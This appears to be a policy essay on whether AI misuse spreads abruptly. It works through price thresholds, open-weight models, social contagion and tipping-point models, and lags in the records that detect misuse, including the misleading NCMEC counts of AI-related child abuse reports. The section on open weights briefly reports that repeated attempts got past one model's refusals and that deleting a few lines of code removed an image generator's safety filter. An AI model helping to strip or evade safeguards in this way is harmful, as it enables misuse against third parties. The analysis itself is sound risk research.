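Other estimates vary because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a decline equivalent to 64-fold a year on a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that the price of economy models halved only every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. The declines within each tier are much slower because Du followed types of model, while the other estimates held the score fixed. An economy model in 2026 is far better than one in 2023, so the price of a particular ability falls faster than the price of an economy model. The price of a fixed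 score is the better guide for a misuse that needs only a certain level of ability, such as writing a passable essay.

Putting these rates into the threshold formula gives the following takeover times for the two invented groups.

| Measure | Price fall per year | Clustered group | Scattered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | 22 months | over 9 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 9 months | 44 months |
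| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 6 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's science score | 40-fold | 4 months | 19 months |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | 64-fold | 3 months | 17 months |

The spread of thresholds matters more than disagreements about the price. When the price falls tenfold a year, the clustered group has a six-month takeover. The price would have to fall 100,000-fold a year for the scattered group's takeover to be as fast.

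The price per token can also mislead, because newer models may use more tokens per task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by getting them to write longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that this is a useful way to look at the problem but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability still falls fast. The hardest tasks AI can do may therefore stay expensive while last year's hard tasks become cheap.

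For ordinary text, money stopped being much of a barrier years ago. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that 750 words from GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.002, so a 1,500-word essay cost less than half a cent. A 40-fold drop from that price would lead hardly any more students to cheat. Falling prices still matter for misuse that consumes a lot of tokens, such as using an AI agent for hours to try to break into a network. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A 40-fold drop would bring that to $25, and some people may well be willing to pay $25 but not $1,000.

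#### From a few developers to everybody

Training costs also matter because they limit who can build a model that isn't subject to anyone else's rules. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as depending on the money spent on computing, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and how efficiently the training method uses it. The amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better methods halved the computing needed for a given image-recognition score every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would halve the cost of reaching a given score about every six and a half months. This agrees well with the actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5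 in 2021.

Falling costs have two effects, according to Pilz and colleagues. More people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and the same money buys a better model (the performance effect). In their illustration, a large AI company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. A mid-sized firm can do so later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company has much better models. They suggest that the company could use its better models to build defences before the ability spreads, though they doubt that this works where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology.

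On this account, the number of possible misusers grows in an orderly way as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption because companies sell access to their models and some publish the weights. Publishing the weights removes the training cost for everyone in a single day.

### Open weights and safeguards

Models with published weights are months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag in general ability was around three months. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months for the period since January. For cyberattack skills, which bear more directly on misuse, it estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

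The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

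When the best models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models can mean a large gap in ability. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This weakens the conclusion of *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), because restricting access to the best closed models still keeps some abilities out of general reach for a time. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A few months may be enough for a company to patch its systems, but not for a legislature to pass a law.

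Safeguards on closed models are also barriers. Refusals take up a misuser's time, monitoring and account bans raise the risk of getting caught, and identity checks limit access. How many people start misusing a model when a safeguard is removed depends on how much it was hindering them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals, so removing them would lead hardly any more people to misuse the model. Bans and monitoring probably deter more people, but they stop working once the weights are public because the developer no longer controls access. Misusers can also remove other protections from a downloaded model. Anderljung and Hazell mention that deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

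In some cases there may be no safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a 2026 test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

An open-weight release can therefore lower several barriers at once. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A would-be attacker who wanted that level of ability could now get it for about 1/45 of the price and without Anthropic's monitoring.

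Running such a model privately may still take expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier, so people who will only use their own computer wait longer for the same capabilities. Others can rent a copy from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them.

### Cheap text may not be what holds misuse back

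This evidence covers only the AI part of a misuse. If the AI accounts for $5 of a total cost of $100, making it free lowers the total by only 5%. Even if thresholds clustered as tightly as in the example and the total cost began at the median threshold, the drop would lead only about 4% of potential misusers to start.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) conclude that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money with fraudulent messages). They looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT made fluent emails almost free. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure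 of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Attacks then stayed roughly stable.

In the threshold model, the Freenom episode was a sudden rise in a barrier. Many phishers apparently stopped because they would not or could not replace the free domain names. If so, thresholds mattered a great deal for domain names rather than text. The evidence is limited, though. The explanation for the drop is the working group's own, and attack counts don't measure whether better-written emails fooled more people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that phishers may just have been slow to adopt AI, and they cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. Fluent writing would not help those scammers. Other frauds have different bottlenecks, such as getting stolen money out of a bank.

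Similar limits may apply to computer code. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a much stronger Anthropic model. But three months is a short time for criminals to change their methods, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

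## Social contagion and tipping points

Farmers bought reapers when the price suited them, whatever their neighbours did, but other decisions depend on how many people have already made them. A student may think it too risky to hand in a chatbot's essay when nobody else does, but quite normal when half the class does. The third premise of the argument for abrupt harms is that misuse spreads through this kind of social contagion. The Bass model represents contagion with a single number, q, and treats all potential users alike, so even a handful of users is enough for adoption to start growing. But people differ in how many others must adopt a practice before they will. A practice may therefore stall after one user in one group and spread to everybody in another that is almost identical.

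### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around a square. Each has a threshold, here the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

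If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

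Here r(t) is the share of people taking part in round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The spread stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already taking part.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that, nearly all 100 do. If we apply the rule with a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at four people. With a standard deviation of 13, it takes eight rounds to reach 16 people and three more to reach 94.

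A wide spread of price thresholds slowed adoption, but a wider spread of social thresholds can trigger it, because more people are willing to go first. A survey of average attitudes would miss this, since two crowds can have the same average but different spreads.

Chance also plays a large part. Suppose that 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter and the rest produce more, though all come from the same city. By the same reasoning, chatbot cheating could spread widely at one school and die out at another whose pupils are equally honest. In a country with thousands of schools, it would then almost certainly spread widely somewhere.

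The model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, which is roughly true of a riot but not of cheating, where students know mostly what their friends do. When Granovetter ran simulations in which friends' behaviour counted for more than strangers', the riot of 100 was very fragile, and in most versions the most common result was a single rioter.

### When one contact is not enough

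One contact can be enough to pass on a disease or a piece of news. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy use the term "complex contagion" for the spread of behaviour that people take up only after several others have, such as joining a risky political movement or adopting an unproven technology.

Suppose two groups of friends at different universities are linked by a single friendship. News of a new essay-writing tool crosses that link immediately, but a student who would cheat only after two friends had done so will not start because of one friend elsewhere. The habit can cross only if several friendships connect the groups, forming what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. They found that as people need more friends to adopt a behavior before they will join in, ties between socially distant people can even slow its spread.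 One reason is that each distant tie replaces a tie within the group that would have reinforced the others.

This result depends on people sticking to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that long ties do speed up the spread when people's behaviour is somewhat random. Someone at the far end of a long tie will occasionally start after seeing only one friend do it, and that person's own group can then take it up.

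AI misuse probably involves both kinds of contagion. People can learn that a tool exists from a single message or post, but they may need to see several others use it before they decide that using it is acceptable. If a misuse is rare because people don't know about the tool, one widely read post could start it across a country at once. If people are waiting for their friends to go first, it should spread from group to group, and an institution that hears about it from its neighbours would have some warning.

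### A tipping point in the laboratory

Before 2018, estimates from theory and observation of how large a minority must be to overturn an established custom ranged from 10% to 40% of a group. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on a single name.

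The experimenters then added confederates who used a different name whatever their partners did. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and all five minorities failed to win over a majority. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in these groups were using the new name at the end, and people who had switched tended to switch back. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and all five minorities won over a majority. Groups with 25% to 27% confederates ended with between 72% and 100% of participants using the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more member than the failed one.

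The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%, so the tipping point in this game was between the two. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be the same elsewhere, because in their model it depends on how many past encounters people consider when choosing. They ran the model with memory lengths of 9 to 13 encounters, which predicted 80% of participants' choices.

The 25% figure would make a poor alarm level for AI misuse. Participants in the experiment lost money whenever they failed to match their partners, whereas a student benefits from handing in a chatbot essay whether or not anyone else does. The confederates also never abandoned the new convention, but many people who try a new tool stop using it. The result is better evidence about what people come to regard as normal, including whether they expect classmates to disapprove, because that does depend on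 agreeing with others.

Records of past sudden changes are little help in finding the tipping point for a particular misuse. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the economists Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler argue that researchers cannot use such records to identify models that predict the next change, so they too ran a laboratory experiment.

### Safety in numbers

Contagion can happen without anyone copying or admiring anyone else. If enforcers can handle only so many cases, each new offender makes the others a little safer. The policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005) compares offenders to prey animals in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department. When there are more offences than enforcers can handle, the risk per offence falls and more people offend, so the same place can settle at either a low or a high level of crime.

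In an invented example, a university faculty has 1,000 students. Cheating with a chatbot would gain each of them between 0 and 5 marks, with the gains spread evenly over that range, and a student who is caught loses 10 marks. Staff can prove and punish 20 cases a term. Each student works out the risk of being caught from the number who cheated last term, and cheats if the gain is larger than the expected loss.

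If n students cheated last term and n is more than 20, the chance of getting caught is 20/n and the expected loss is 200/n marks. When n is 40 or less, the expected loss is at least 5 marks and nobody cheats. When n is above 40, the share of students who stand to gain more than 200/n marks is 1 − 40/n, so next term's number is:

n(next) = 1,000 − 40,000/n

The number of students who cheat, n, stays the same from term to term if n is zero or if n² − 1,000n + 40,000 = 0, which gives n ≈ 42 and n ≈ 958. The tipping point is about 42 students. Cheating dies out if it starts below that number, and otherwise grows until about 958 students cheat.

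| Term | Starting with 41 cheats | Starting with 43 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 43 |
| 2 | 24 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 427 |
| 4 | 0 | 906 |
| 5 | 0 | 956 |
| 6 | 0 | 958 |

If two more students cheat in the first term, almost everybody ends up cheating instead of nobody. The number of students cheating rises from 70 to 906 in two terms, so a faculty that takes a year to appoint more investigators will act too late.

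A product launch can push the number of cheats over the tipping point. If 30 students try cheating with a new tool, the practice dies out. If a free trial leads 60 students to cheat for one term, the faculty ends up with about 958 cheats, even if the tool then goes back to its old price. A tool can also lower the tipping point. If better AI writing makes each case twice as hard to prove, so that staff can handle only 10 a term, the tipping point drops to about 20, and the same 30 students are enough to bring in nearly everyone.

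The students in this example know exactly how many others cheated. In the economist Raaj Sah's model, from *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1990), people have to guess the risk of punishment from their own experience and that of their acquaintances. Past crime rates therefore affect present ones, and two groups in similar economic circumstances can have different amounts of crime. If these students also had to guess, those with honest friends might go on believing that the risk was high long after it had collapsed. Cheating would then spread more slowly and less evenly than in the table.

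Schrag and Scotchmer (1997), in *The self-reinforcing nature of crime*, also formally model how enforcement becomes overloaded. Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, gives a version in which everyone is perfectly informed. Tabarrok's model implies that forecasters who assume a constant arrest rate will underestimate both increases and decreases in crime.

Tabarrok accepts that capacity is not fixed, since governments hire more police when crime rises, but thinks the public reacts slowly. The two stable levels exist only if offenders respond to a falling risk of punishment faster than the institution responds to rising crime. A university whose misconduct staff are fixed by an annual budget meets this condition fairly well, but a platform that can change its automatic filters in a day does not, because its capacity grows with the number of offences.

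### Getting back down

Once cheating has become widespread, the faculty cannot eliminate it with the effort that would have prevented it. The table shows what happens if the faculty permanently changes the number of cases it can handle.

| Cases staff can handle per term | High stable level | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 980 | 20 |
| 20 | 958 | 42 |
| 40 | 912 | 88 |
| 100 | 724 | 276 |
| 126 or more | none | none |

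Doubling the capacity cuts the number of cheats only from 958 to 912. An administrator who tried this for a year would probably conclude that enforcement does not work. The high level of cheating disappears only when capacity reaches 126 cases a term, more than six times the original.

A temporary increase in capacity can be enough, though. If the faculty can handle 200 cases a term, the number of cheats falls from 958 to 583, then to 313, then to zero. By then the faculty has punished 600 students and can go back to handling 20 cases a term. If it had kept the number of cheats below 42 from the start, it would have punished a few dozen students at most.

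Tabarrok gives two real cases in which crime may have had two stable levels. When the governor of Indiana sent state troopers into the city of Gary, critics said crime would return once the troopers left. Tabarrok points out that it need not return if crime has two stable levels. In New York, vandals repainted subway cars as soon as the authorities cleaned them, until the city cleaned nearly all of them within a short time. Neither case shows that two stable levels existed, because the Gary case is only a conjecture about what might follow, and New York may have changed other things at the same time.

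Kleiman argues that an authority can get people to obey a rule without extra capacity to punish them, by announcing whom it will punish first. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), which explains work with Beau Kilmer, gives an example in which Al and Bob must each pay $10 to obey a rule or risk a $15 penalty. The authority can punish only one violation. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50 on average, which is less than $10, so both break it. If the authority announces that it will always punish Al first, Al obeys. Bob is then the only possible target, so he obeys too, and nobody pays a penalty.

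The faculty could do the same by naming 25 students whose work it will check first. Even if all 25 cheated, each would have an 80% chance of getting caught and an expected loss of 8 marks, more than anyone can gain by cheating. Once they stop, staff can add the next 25 while keeping the first group at the top of the list. This could be slow, because covering everybody takes 40 groups, or 40 terms at one group a term.

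This works only if people know the order and believe it. Kleiman thinks that many offenders are not perfectly rational, and that swift and predictable penalties usually deter them more than severe ones. Kleiman concluded from two American programmes, one for people on probation and one against a local drug market, that concentrating enforcement is workable. With AI-written essays, staff may also be unable to prove who cheated, even when they check only 25 students.

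The case for acting early doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, conclude from simple models of illegal markets that the same enforcement has more effect before a market grows than after. People who have learned to misuse an AI tool also keep the skill, and sometimes a downloaded copy of the model, however strict the rules become.

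### Imitation or a shared cause

People can start doing something at the same time without influencing each other. The sociologist Max Weber's example was a street where everybody puts up an umbrella when it begins to rain. Similarly, thousands of students could start using a free chatbot for essays within the same few weeks because it had become available to all of them, and the rise might look just like contagion.

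The best-known study of contagion in the spread of a new product followed 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began prescribing tetracycline, a new antibiotic, in the 1950s. The resulting book, *Medical Innovation*, by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, became a standard example of a practice spreading through professional networks. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalyzed the same data with added figures on the drug's advertising. After controlling for marketing, it found no contagion effects.

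Tetracycline's history makes this plausible. Its first manufacturer, Lederle, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, and its sales representatives visited them all. The drug was also chemically similar to two successful antibiotics already on the market, so doctors had little reason to wait for colleagues' opinions. When interviewers asked doctors what had first influenced them, 57% named sales representatives and 7% named colleagues. However, the doctors' answers do not entirely rule out influence from colleagues, because 28% named colleagues as their last source of information before adopting the drug, more than named any other source.

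*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011), a later study of a different drug, did find contagion among doctors, even after controlling for marketing. The effect depended on how far the doctors saw themselves as opinion leaders and how heavily the colleagues influencing them used the drug. Marketing can create a false appearance of contagion, but controlling for it does not always make contagion disappear.

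Another difficulty is that people tend to choose friends who resemble them. Two friends who both cheat may have become friends partly because neither took the course seriously, and each might have started cheating without the other.

#### Why more data may not settle it

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1991) showed that even large amounts of data on behaviour often cannot separate imitation from other causes. He called this the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour is calculated from its members' behaviour, so finding that people resemble their group is a bit like finding that a person moves in step with their mirror image.

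Suppose that a student's chance of cheating is:

y = βm + γz

Here m is the share of the class that cheats, β is the strength of imitation, z is the pressure of deadlines, which is the same for the whole class, and γ is the direct effect of that pressure. Averaging over the class gives m = βm + γz, so:

m = γz/(1 − β)

By comparing many classes, a researcher can measure γ/(1 − β), but not β (the strength of imitation) and γ (the effect of pressure) separately. If β is 0 and γ is 0.4, a class with a pressure of 1 has a cheating rate of 40% without any imitation. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the rate is also 40%, but imitation accounts for half of it. Both explanations fit every class equally well, so surveying more classes does not help distinguish them.

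Manski found that researchers have a better chance of measuring imitation if they know which group each person looks to and if the group's make-up is moderately related to the personal circumstances that affect behaviour. If the two are unrelated, or if one completely determines the other, researchers cannot measure imitation from the data. Manski suggests that this is why many economists can still regard social effects as spurious while many sociologists regard them as fundamental.

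### Evidence that would separate the two

An experiment can help distinguish imitation from shared deadline pressure. In the class with a 40% cheating rate, suppose a lecturer picks half the students at random and removes their deadline pressure. If there is no imitation, those students stop cheating and the rest continue at 40%. If β is 0.5, 10% of the relieved students still cheat, as do 30% of the others. The class average falls to 20% in both cases, but the rate among students whose deadlines did not change should fall only if they are responding to their classmates.

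Universities could also assign students to rooms or project groups at random, so that students don't choose peers who are already like them. They could then check whether students placed with someone who already misuses AI are more likely to start. A difference would still not prove that students copied the misuse, since the roommate or group member may have influenced them in other ways, for example by not studying.

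When an experiment isn't possible, timing provides weaker evidence. If a shared cause such as a product launch or a price cut is responsible, misuse should rise at about the same time in schools that have no contact with each other. Contagion should produce a more scattered pattern, with misuse appearing earlier in places linked to schools where it is already common. The records need exact dates because a shared cause can also produce a scattered pattern if it reaches places at different times, as when an advertising campaign moves from city to city.

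Asking misusers how they started takes little effort and is sometimes useful, particularly for learning where they found a tool or a prompt. But they may lie, and the doctors gave different answers when asked about their first influence than when asked about their last.

Showing that there is a tipping point takes stronger evidence than showing contagion, because imitation can speed up a practice that would have spread anyway. The clearest sign would be misuse that stays high after its original cause has gone. If a developer withdraws a free tool or restores a safeguard, and no equally easy substitute is available, misuse that depended only on that shared cause should fall back roughly to its old level. If there is a tipping point and misuse has passed it, much of the misuse should remain. Habit could have the same effect, so a researcher would also want to know whether new people were still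 starting.

An institution usually has to act before such evidence is available, and the best response depends on which explanation is correct. If students start because others have, stopping the first 30 may prevent hundreds of later cases. If they all start because a tool has become free, it prevents only those 30, and the effort would do more good if directed at the tool's price, its safeguards or the design of the assessment.

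## Detection lag: jumps in the record and jumps in the harm

Institutions mostly learn about misuse from complaints, company reports, police files and news stories. The fourth premise of the argument for abrupt harms is that these records lag behind the harm, so institutions start responding late. A long enough lag can hide a real jump. Records can also jump without a jump in harm, because someone has started looking harder or counting differently. This happened in 2025 with the main US figures on AI-related child abuse material, and the public didn't find out for half a year.

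### What a record measures

The number of cases that enter a record in a given month depends on how many cases happened in earlier months, how likely each was to reach the record at all, and how long the reports took to arrive:

R(t) = Σ H(t − k) × p(t − k) × g(k), summed over all delays k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here R(t) is the number of cases recorded in month t, H(t − k) is the number that happened k months earlier, p(t − k) is the chance that a case from that month ever reaches the record, and g(k) is the share of reports that take k months to arrive.

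Suppose that every report takes exactly L months, p stays constant and the harm doubles every T months. This month's record then describes the harm of L months ago, when it was 2^(L/T) times smaller than it is now. Therefore:

H(t) = 2^(L/T) × R(t)/p

If a harm doubles every 2 months and is recorded 8 months late, it doubles four times during the lag. The harm is then 16 times what the record shows, even after correcting for cases that nobody reports. If only one case in ten is ever reported, the record shows one case in 160. A harm that doubles once a year would grow only 1.6-fold during the same lag.

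Real delays vary, and the quickest reports matter most. If harm doubles every two months and every report takes 8 months, the record reflects a sixteenth of the current harm. If half the reports arrive at once and the other half take 16 months, the average delay is still 8 months, but the record reflects about half of the current harm.

A constant lag delays the recorded curve without changing its shape. At the invented university where chatbot use doubles monthly at first, about 5,000 students use the chatbot in the tenth month, but with an 8-month lag, staff have records of only about 40. The record reaches 5,000 in the eighteenth month, after nearly every eventual user has started.

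The shape of the record changes when p or the delay changes. Suppose a harm holds steady at 1,000 cases a month throughout, and 10% of them (p = 10%) reach the record after 8 months. If better detection raises that share to 50%, the monthly record climbs from 100 to 500 and stays there. If the institution instead starts processing reports immediately, the backlog arrives together with the current month's reports, so the record rises to 900 cases for one month and then returns to 100.

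### How a record can jump on its own

A new detector can increase recorded cases without any increase in harm. A university that buys software for spotting AI-written text will probably record more cheating next term even if no more students cheat. A new reporting category can also create a jump in the record. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline began counting AI-related reports only in January 2023, so that series starts then even if there were earlier cases.

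A new legal duty can greatly increase the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online platforms to report suspected child sex trafficking, as they already had to do for abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which attributes the rise to the law and calls the new figures more realistic.

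If better detection alone raises a record K-fold, the old detection rate was at most 1/K, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. The trafficking reports rose 12.5-fold, so if the harm did not change, platforms had been reporting at most 8% of cases. That is believable, since they had no duty to report them.

One company that files many reports can also shift the total. Just over 300 companies reported to the CyberTipline in 2025, and five of them filed more than 75% of all reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. American companies must report abuse material when they become aware of it, so a company that scans more files will report more.

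Press attention can raise or lower the count in any record that depends on news stories. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that more public interest in AI leads to more reported incidents. But as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage, and the paper suggests that this underreporting is probably the much larger effect. A harm that has become common may therefore appear to have levelled off.

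### The CyberTipline's AI-related reports

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Reports rose 22-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the harm itself had grown at that rate, it would have doubled every 2.7 months, faster than almost any institution could respond.

The first figures for 2025 came out that July, when the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline described AI-generated images flooding the internet, but the number did not support this, as Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026). Companies ticked the same "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form whether they had found an AI-generated image, a user's failed attempt to make one, or a real photograph in AI training data.

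Amazon's reports were all of the last type. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that NCMEC had little idea where the material came from because Amazon had supplied almost no information. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had been using software to compare files from the public web with a database of known abuse images, to remove any matches before training its models.

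Even this overstated the problem. Amazon had set its software to flag loose matches to avoid missing anything. Its staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from 2025, confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false alarms. About 73% of the year's AI-related reports were therefore false alarms from one company's scanner, and the confirmed material was not AI-generated.

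Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that the misreading lasted about six months. During that time, the press release for a Senate bill cited the New York Times article and repeated its claim that AI-generated material had proliferated. Here the detection lag was a delay in correcting the record, which made the harm look abrupt to lawmakers even though most of the evidence for a jump was wrong.

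#### What is left without Amazon

Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025, six times the 2024 total. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so growth outside Amazon may have been higher. If all of those reports had the AI box ticked, reports from everyone else rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000.

Of the 400,000 reports, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 that involved people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. Another 12,000 came from other companies that found suspected material in training data, and 3,000 concerned other uses of AI. The role of AI is unknown in the remaining 200,000 or so, which matches the figure in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The article also cites a warning from the child safety institute Childlight that reporting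 practices can create the appearance of a surge.

Even the useful reports are hard to interpret. OpenAI, the second-largest reporter in the first half of 2025, filed 75,027, up from 947 a year earlier, according to TechStory. Reports rose 79-fold, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the earlier reports covered more than three pieces each and the later ones about one. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 3.5-fold over roughly the same period, based on figures from Bengio and colleagues. Reported content per user therefore rose about 6.5-fold, which could be due to more misuse, better detection or new features that gave people more to misuse.

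The industry as a whole also under-labeled AI-generated files during the period of Amazon's false alarms. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated. They marked just over 11,000 between January 2023 and December 2025, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 in the same reports. Relying on the companies' file labels would have missed over 90% of the AI-generated files that staff found, while counting the ticked boxes would have included more than a million reports unrelated to AI-generated images.

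### Counts that analysts confirmed

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, has analysts assess the images it counts. Its figures contain far fewer false alarms, but they still vary widely depending on what it counts.

| What the IWF counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with AI material, first half of 2024 and of 2025 | 42 | 210 | up 400% |
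| AI videos, 2024 and 2025 | 13 | 3,443 | up 265-fold |
| AI images, 2024 and 2025 | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about 35% |
| AI images and videos together, 2024 and 2025 | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| AI images, all of 2025 and first half of 2026 | 4,586 | 6,310 | up 38% in half the time |

The web page figures come from The Japan Times (2025), the video figures from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), and the 2025 image figures from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 14% rise comes from IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) and implies about 7,000 images for 2024. The latest count comes from the bdnews24 article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). A 2025 news report that the problem had grown by 400% and a year-end summary that put the growth at 14% could both be accurate.

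The jump in videos is probably real. If better detection alone explained a 265-fold rise, the IWF would have been finding fewer than 0.4% of the videos it could find a year later, which is hard to believe because it had been monitoring AI material since early 2023. Finding more pages of the same kind doesn't explain the rise either, since the number of web pages with AI material rose only fivefold while the number of videos went from two to 1,286. Analysts could still have found a few sites with very large collections, which would make the growth look more sudden than it was.

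The recorded fall in images is more doubtful. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 that stopped working because the styles had become so varied. If analysts mistook more AI images for photographs, the count could have fallen while the number in circulation rose. Better technology can thus make AI images harder to detect as the harm grows.

AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. The IWF's figures can't be compared directly with NCMEC's totals, because NCMEC counts reports rather than images and the two organisations find material differently. The growth rates are still worth comparing. In the IWF's counts, nothing except videos grew nearly as fast as NCMEC's total appeared to.

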